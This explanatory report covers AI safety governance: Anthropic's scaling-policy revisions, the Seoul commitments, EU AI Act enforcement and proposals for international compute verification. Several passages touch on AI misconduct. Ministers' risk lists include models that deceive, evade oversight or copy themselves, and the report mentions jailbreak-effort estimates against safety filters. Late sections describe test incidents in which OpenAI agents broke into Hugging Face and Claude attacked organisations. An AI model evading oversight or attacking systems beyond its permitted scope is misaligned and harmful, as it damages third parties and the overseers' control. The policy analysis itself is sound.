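Governments would take the last step, since Hubinger thought they were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and the rest are "charging ahead recklessly". Eventually, a developer whose model might be able to seize power would have to show that it understood the model's internal workings well enough to rule out deception. Interpretability, the study of these workings, could not yet provide such proof. A developer that failed would have to stop scaling until interpretability improved, which would give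 it good reason to spend more on the research.

Hubinger presented this as one possible route to a good outcome and did not expect it to happen by default. He was very worried that any of the steps could fail. As an illustration, if each of the four steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time.

### Why companies could not do it alone

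Christiano's estimate of a tenfold cut in risk assumed very good policies, implemented effectively. The benefit also depends on how many companies adopt them. Suppose five developers each add the same small risk of a catastrophe, *r*, so that the total is 5*r*. If two of them adopt very good policies and cut their contributions to 0.1*r* each, the total falls to 3.2*r*. That is a 36% reduction, compared with 90% if all five did the same.

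| Developers with very good policies | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5.0*r* | 0% |
| 1 of 5 | 4.1*r* | 18% |
| 2 of 5 | 3.2*r* | 36% |
| 3 of 5 | 2.3*r* | 54% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.4*r* | 72% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5*r* | 90% |

If four of five developers adopt scaling policies, which matches Hubinger's 80%, the fifth accounts for 71% of the remaining risk. A law requiring the fifth to follow the same rules would cut the remaining risk by nearly two-thirds.

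Adding the risks together is a good approximation only when they are small. If *r* is 1%, the exact reduction with two adopters is about 35%. The assumption that all five developers are equally risky matters more. If the two adopters had the most advanced models and accounted for 80% of the total risk, their policies would reduce it by 72%. But they might not keep their lead if they slowed down. With five equally risky developers, as in the table, the whole benefit of the two policies would disappear if the other three became 60% riskier. That could happen if they rushed to overtake or ended up with the strongest models.

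METR's escape clause was meant for this situation, but it mainly protects the careful company's competitive position. A company that uses it gives up some or all of its own tenfold cut. The outcome in the last row of the table is hard to reach unless something binds every developer.

### What had worked by 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, together with an assessment of how the original theory had turned out.

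The policy's clearest success was its effect inside Anthropic. The company said the policy had pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, agreed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had driven this work. He thought many departments had to cooperate to resist jailbreaks and would have had other priorities without a public goal. He was unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

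Others doubted how strong the safeguards were. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that about ten hours' work could jailbreak basically any model. Someone who had helped attack Anthropic's filters replied that getting past the biology filter had taken more like 40 hours, and that the weakness was fixed after they reported it. Either figure would be a small part of the work of building a weapon, though repeated attempts make an attacker easier to notice.

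Anthropic's scaling policy spread to other companies and partly into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers all require companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. But Karnofsky acknowledged that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers were much more willing to require what companies already did, and cared enormously about not slowing the industry down.

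The third link failed in a way that few people had discussed in 2023. Anthropic's models became good enough to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

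A cautious company should act when it can no longer show that a model is safe, but a sceptical government will act only when someone can show that the model is dangerous. In 2023, the designers of company scaling policies seem to have expected the second point to come soon after the first. If it comes years later, a company that keeps its promise stops while its competitors continue.

Anthropic wrote that governments had meanwhile moved slowly on safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. It still thought effective government action was necessary and achievable, but no longer expected it to follow naturally as models became more capable.

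Anthropic's scaling policy included requirements the company might be unable to meet alone. The policy implied that at higher levels Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from hackers working for states. According to a RAND report, the strongest standard of protection was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) so that it was easy to meet, but the company thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, but according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly did.

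### What replaced the promise to pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions in detail, and these are the main changes:

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release, with some exceptions | No general promise to pause; Anthropic explains its decision in a Risk Report |
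| Starting point for future safeguards | A high standard, which Anthropic might lower if competitors did less | A lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from states | A commitment for a future level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Plans for improvement | Safeguards tied to each level | A published Roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |

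Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and these cover some models that it uses only internally. If the company decides to go ahead partly because its competitors are already creating similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Independent experts have to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount of the text, though the company was already trying out such reviews.

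Version 3.0 also reversed part of the original policy's reasoning. In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. The second version, which took effect in October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 3.0, competitors' behaviour became central to Anthropic's decisions.

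Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times. On 8 July, the table of contents of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still listed the recommendations to industry first, ahead of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky said that he and METR had wanted to push companies to improve safeguards faster, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a voluntary pause by one company "was never a major part of the hope", but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to one.

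Karnofsky also thought Anthropic's promise had begun to do harm. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would hurt it badly and do little for the public. That put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself. He expected Risk Reports to be more honest, because an alarming conclusion would no longer automatically damage the company.

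He thought a lone pause would probably fail as a warning too, because Anthropic could not yet prove that its models were dangerous. It would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought the leader in a race was better placed to propose a truce than a company that had dropped out. He didn't rule out a unilateral pause in the future, and he had a private document describing when one might make sense. But he doubted that anyone could write down the right conditions in advance.

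Karnofsky believed that some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He rejected the idea that companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gladly be careful if it could be sure that the others would be. If he is right, a voluntary agreement among developers would probably fail even if they could verify compliance. A law would not depend on their goodwill, so this part of his argument strengthens the case for regulation.

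Karnofsky and Anthropic, his employer, gave somewhat different reasons for the change. Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory political climate, the ambiguous evidence, and the requirements it could not meet alone. Karnofsky said that the main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. A more active government might make the old approach workable again on Anthropic's account, but on Karnofsky's, any policy with rigid thresholds set years in advance would still have serious problems.

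Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI were critical at first but became more favourable as they studied the new version. If Anthropic had kept its promise, they reasoned, it could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even if it wasn't. They preferred an open change to either outcome, partly because they had always thought a pause unlikely. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return.

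### Was it a broken promise?

Habryka made the most detailed accusation. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. He had said for years that no company could protect its weights that well, and people at Anthropic had dismissed his doubts.

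He thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable," as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). But he argued that the company had benefited from the promise and should now face the consequences of breaking it. Mowshowitz agreed, adding that it was better to announce the change early than to break the promise quietly later.

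Anthropic's published statements support Williams and Freund's account of how the company presented its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described its own as something "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps its most notable feature. In May 2025, the opening lines of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The policy already included the exception for competitors by then, but Williams and Freund found it in a footnote.

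Hubinger became the focus of the argument because of his 2023 reply to a critic, who had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger had replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in bold, and accused the critic of not having read the document. In 2026, he said he had only been explaining where the policy's lines were, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He added that he had always said the theory behind RSPs depended heavily on their becoming regulation. Since he now considered that extremely unlikely, he said, people should put less weight on the theory, and version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

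Hubinger's account of the theory is accurate. Under the plan in his 2023 essay, governments would enact binding rules before any developer had to prove that a model capable of seizing power was safe. A reader who commented in early 2025 already thought the plan looked worse, seeing no likely path to durable regulation or to most companies having reasonable policies. But the theory explains how the world was supposed to become safe, while Habryka's complaint concerns what Anthropic said it would do in the meantime. Anthropic's September 2023 policy did not make the pause conditional on regulation or on other companies' behaviour, except in an extreme emergency. METR published a much broader escape clause within days, and Anthropic could have adopted something similar at once, but it did not do so until the second version of its policy.

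Habryka likened Hubinger's defence to defending a website that promised never to share private messages, then changed its privacy policy and shared them. The comparison explains why people felt misled, though it is a little unfair because Anthropic changed its policy before it had trained a model that it judged to require a pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, conceded that the company's early text and many of its employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. Thomas thought this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism.

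The promise may have done more serious harm by weakening the case for the regulation on which the plan depended. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas replied that the intention was the opposite, to make such rules more likely by showing that they worked. The laws in California and New York suggest that the policies did help bring about disclosure rules. It is much harder to know whether stricter laws would have passed without the policies. SB 1047 failed for many reasons, including opposition from companies that had RSPs of their own.

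Habryka concluded that the AI safety community, which had put much of its talent into this plan, should campaign directly for rules to slow AI down now. Karnofsky answered that proposals for an immediate pause had made even less progress than conditional ones. He added that testing models for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had at least changed what companies did. Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, read the new policy as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that raised an alarm.

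Williams and Freund thought that if the trouble was that no company could realistically act alone, Anthropic should press harder for strong regulation. Later in 2026, Anthropic drafted its own federal bill, but the bill is weaker than the recommendations in version 3.0. Under those recommendations, every developer of a sufficiently capable model should make a strong argument that it will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Karnofsky compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government, which would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic could not produce about its own models.

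## What were the Seoul commitments supposed to grow into?

Company scaling policies could lead to common rules only if most developers wrote them. In 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments tried to get the other developers to write them too. On 21 May 2024 they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks (a broader name for the same kind of document) by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

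Sixteen AI developers signed the Seoul commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. A Chinese signature was new, since China had stayed out of the Bletchley statement on testing.

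### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It would also describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below those thresholds and monitor how close its models were to crossing them.

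Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. A company would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. In the extreme, if no safeguards could keep the risk below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A dangerous ability alone would not require a company to stop, because a model that could help someone make a nerve agent might stay below the thresholds if its developer could reliably prevent people from using that ability.

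The commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and no outside body decides whether it has crossed them. A company may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would itself increase risk, though it should share the details with trusted bodies such as its government. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders can argue that it has nothing to report.

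### What the governments promised

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the session but did not join the statement.

The ministers named two kinds of risk that could become severe. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which these risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They also recognised an "increasing role" for governments in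 promoting credible outside evaluations.

As at Bletchley, the British summary went further than the document. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers had agreed only to a plan and an ambition. The duty they acknowledged to manage risks also covered only models that were commercially or publicly available, which leaves out a model that a lab keeps for its own use.

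Governments did not agree on shared risk thresholds at the Paris summit, so the commitments relied on each of the sixteen companies to judge for itself how much risk was too much. Shared thresholds would have provided an outside standard for judging each company's framework.

### What researchers expected to follow

The British government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes reactions to the Seoul commitments. People quoted in a press release are usually friendly to its subject, but several of the researchers made clear that they saw the commitments as a beginning.

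Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, wanted international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI research in China, thought thresholds should be interoperable, so that each company's precautions would protect everyone else too. The sixteen companies had promised neither, and they could all keep their commitments while setting thresholds that were incompatible with one another.

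Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards, help the public judge whether each company was doing enough, and inform policy around the world. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation between labs, saw them as a significant step towards effective regulation at a time when officials did not know enough about what the labs were doing to assess the risks.

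Laws were supposed to follow the Seoul commitments. Bengio wrote that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" and was a step towards an international regime. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, but neither he nor Bengio gave a date for new rules.

*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from the time, gave a more mixed assessment. Its author considered this nearly the best commitment the companies could have made, short of all adopting one specific scaling policy. But few people read the existing policies closely or checked whether companies followed them, so a company might publish an almost meaningless framework without anyone noticing. Most signatories employed nobody working on alignment or dangerous-capability evaluations. The author also regretted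 that the commitments did not mention scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) or a lab's internal use of its own models, which might carry much of the risk.

Some researchers tried to fill in the missing detail. A January 2025 paper, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a signatory might disclose about a training run, including its expected start and end dates, the amount of computation, whether the data contains biological sequences, the location and owner of the computing cluster, and whether the company expects the model to approach a risk threshold. Biden's executive order had required similar disclosures until that month.

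### Who published a framework

Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined the original sixteen companies after Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from soon after the Paris deadline, includes eleven published frameworks from the twenty signatories, ten of them from the original sixteen. xAI's was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

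Nvidia published its framework soon afterwards. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December. Six signatories had published nothing that METR recognised as a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Publishing a document was the easier part. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Later that year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements:

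| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 of 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
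| A schedule for evaluations | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 of 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 of 12 | None |

Every company included the procedural elements. The gaps were mostly in elements that could cost a company money, such as halting a release or a training run. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague threshold counted as much as a precise one. Some frameworks also covered different risks. Cohere's dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code, which are real harms but not the catastrophic ones the commitments were about.

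The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that four of those six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and is hardly neutral, but seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, did the grading. They gave Anthropic's framework the highest mark, a B−, and Mistral's efforts an F.

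The reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds were not binding in practice.

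The retreat on pauses is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the commitments, which makes no exception for companies whose competitors are reckless. The companies did reserve the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, as Anthropic did at length. But that right covered only how they would meet the commitments, and giving up the promise to stop changes the commitment itself.

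### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 29 August, in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), 63 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign.

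According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google published a simplified six-page model card (a document on how a company built and tested a model) about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. The parliamentarians complained that the card had no substantive detail on outside testing, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK institute had taken part. They asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, even one it called "experimental", to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

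Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. This weakens the charge that nobody independent had looked at the model but strengthens the complaint about openness, because signatories had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks. Google could have done that with one sentence in March, but the public wasn't told until five months later. The complaint about delay is less clear-cut, since the commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model.

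Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. Under the commitments' definition of a frontier model, any company can make this argument about a release slightly weaker than its best model.

Nobody had the authority to settle these disputes. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but could not force it to answer their three requests.

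### How the EU turned frameworks into a legal duty

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that neglects comparable duties risks a fine. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it, inform companies that build products on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, those that could cause large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattacks, and test them for weaknesses, including by simulating attacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expects these developers to notify it as soon as they know they are developing such a model.

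The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that these developers must address. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which Trump's 2026 testing order leaves out.

A code of practice explains how to comply with the law. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

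The code takes its central mechanism from company scaling policies. In the passage METR quotes, signatories define tiers for each large-scale risk. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company must therefore always define the next tier in advance, which Anthropic had not done when it reached ASL-3.

But more than a year after ministers in Seoul planned to identify shared thresholds, the EU's code still left developers to define the tiers themselves.

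### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises these rules and gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The European Commission describes informal "compliance dialogues" with developers, which it had held since the previous summer, as its first tool of choice. If these fail, it can take stronger measures:

1. It can formally demand documents and information.
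2. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. It can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine the developer.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek.

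The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks.

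The first hard case came from accidents during testing that summer, when more than 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

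Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

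Lawyers also disagreed about whether the Act applies to these cases, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act has exemptions for research, and these models attacked real organisations during the labs' tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the Act is read more narrowly, the EU's rules will have much the same gap as the Seoul ministers' statement, because neither will properly cover a dangerous model before anyone outside the company can use it.

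In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In the four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

The AI Office has few people for the more demanding steps. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the critics of Anthropic's scaling policy.

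### Is a duty to have a framework what researchers wanted?

Hendrycks and Garfinkel were largely right about what would follow. The EU, California and New York used the voluntary frameworks as a model for their laws. People who hoped in 2024 that companies would have to write down their thresholds and answer to a regulator for them saw this happen in Europe within about two years, which is quick for legislation on a new technology.

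Barnes's hope for agreed red lines has fared much worse. Under both the European code and the American state laws, two companies with equally dangerous models can set different thresholds, so one can release its model while the other holds back. A regulator that enforces each company's own framework makes companies keep their promises, but it doesn't decide how much risk the public should have to accept. Under the licensing that researchers described in 2023, the regulator would have made that decision.

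Companies also change what they are willing to promise when their promises become enforceable. A company once risked little more than online criticism if it broke a pledge to halt development. Once a state attorney general or the AI Office can act on a breach, company lawyers have a reason to soften the pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but they also weakened their pause pledges. Some of them cited competition, which may be the whole explanation, but the law probably did nothing to encourage firmer pledges.

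The Commission can counter this better than California can, because it can require a developer to reduce a risk that the developer's own framework allows. To do that, it has to know what the model can do. In November, Russell, other researchers and several campaign groups warned EU leaders in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market.

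Even then, an order from Brussels would apply only in the EU. An American company could withdraw its model there and keep selling it elsewhere, or go on using it internally to build the next one. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, so a serious penalty could also start a trade dispute. Bengio had described the Seoul commitments as a step towards an international regime, which even a strict regional law cannot replace in this respect.

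## What international limits did researchers foresee, and when?

National and regional laws have little force abroad, so several groups of researchers designed international limits, mostly between March and November 2023. Their designs ranged from a panel of scientists who would write reports to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

### Inspectors for superintelligence

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published six days after Altman's Senate testimony. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They proposed an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Any project above a certain level of capability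 or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on release. The new agency could find such projects partly by tracking computing power and electricity use.

OpenAI also suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up one project that the existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. The second idea needs an accepted measure of capability, so in practice it might have become a limit on how fast the size of training runs could grow. When runs were growing about fourfold a year, a twofold limit would have let the largest run grow eightfold in three years instead of about 64-fold.

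Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, took a wider view. The eleven authors, who included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four kinds of institution:

| Institution | What it would do | A precedent | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political interference |
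| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | The IAEA | Keeping up with the technology and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI, especially to poorer countries | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Useful models can also be dangerous |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and access to models for safety work | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing safety researchers away from the labs |

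Only the second could restrain a developer, and Ho and colleagues were unsure whether it should monitor compliance at all.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out a design in much more detail. They borrowed it from aviation, where a UN body sets safety standards and countries can keep out airlines from places that fall short. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify whole countries, and it would work like this:

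1. The countries with advanced AI industries start to regulate their own companies.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. Each state licenses the development and release of models above a threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations. It also licenses the companies that train them and any data centre above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips.
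4. Before training a large model, a company tells its national regulator about the method, the data and the hardware. The company or an outside tester assesses the risks, and the regulator can check that the training ran on the declared hardware.
5. Data centres turn away unlicensed companies and projects, account for the advanced chips they buy, and report customers who train frontier models.
6. The IAIO examines whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
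7. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to them.

If a company trained a large model without a licence, its national regulator would punish it, and the data centre that rented it the chips could lose its own licence. If the government ignored the violation, the IAIO could withdraw the country's certificate. The country's AI companies would then lose their customers in every certified state and their supply of new chips.

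Sanctions are often weak because each country would rather keep trading and leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggested making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledged that this would take more political will at the start, and that the arrangement could collapse if a few key markets left.

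The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would inspect governments rather than labs, because inspectors inside a frontier lab might learn its training methods and pass them to a rival country. Leaving lab inspections to national regulators would keep most of those secrets at home. Smaller countries without the staff to supervise AI companies could ask the IAIO to monitor those companies directly.

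Trager and colleagues cited civil aviation as evidence that such arrangements work, since accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engineering must explain much of that decline. Aviation is also easier to regulate than AI, because an aircraft has to land where officials can ground it. A trade ban has much less effect on a company that uses a dangerous model only internally. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence AI, which they expected to take longer to control, so a government could avoid the rules by bringing a project under its armed forces.

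### How inspectors could detect a training run

All of these schemes need a way to catch a developer that lies about what it has trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed getting the evidence from the chips. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model from 2022.)

Software built into each chip would briefly freeze it at random moments, on average once every ten days in his example, and record a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the model weights in the chip's memory. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, but anyone who has the weights can check that they match it. The owner would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions.

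Inspectors would then pick chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would check each chip's serial number to make sure the owner hadn't secretly sold it, look for tampering, and read the fingerprints. The owner would have to produce a transcript of a training run that leads to those fingerprints. Shavit thought it plausible that a false transcript would be very hard to construct, though he presented this as a problem for further research. A genuine transcript would show how much computation and what kind of data the run used, so inspectors could tell whether it broke the rules. Governments would also track new chips from the few factories that make them, so no owner could hide a large stock.

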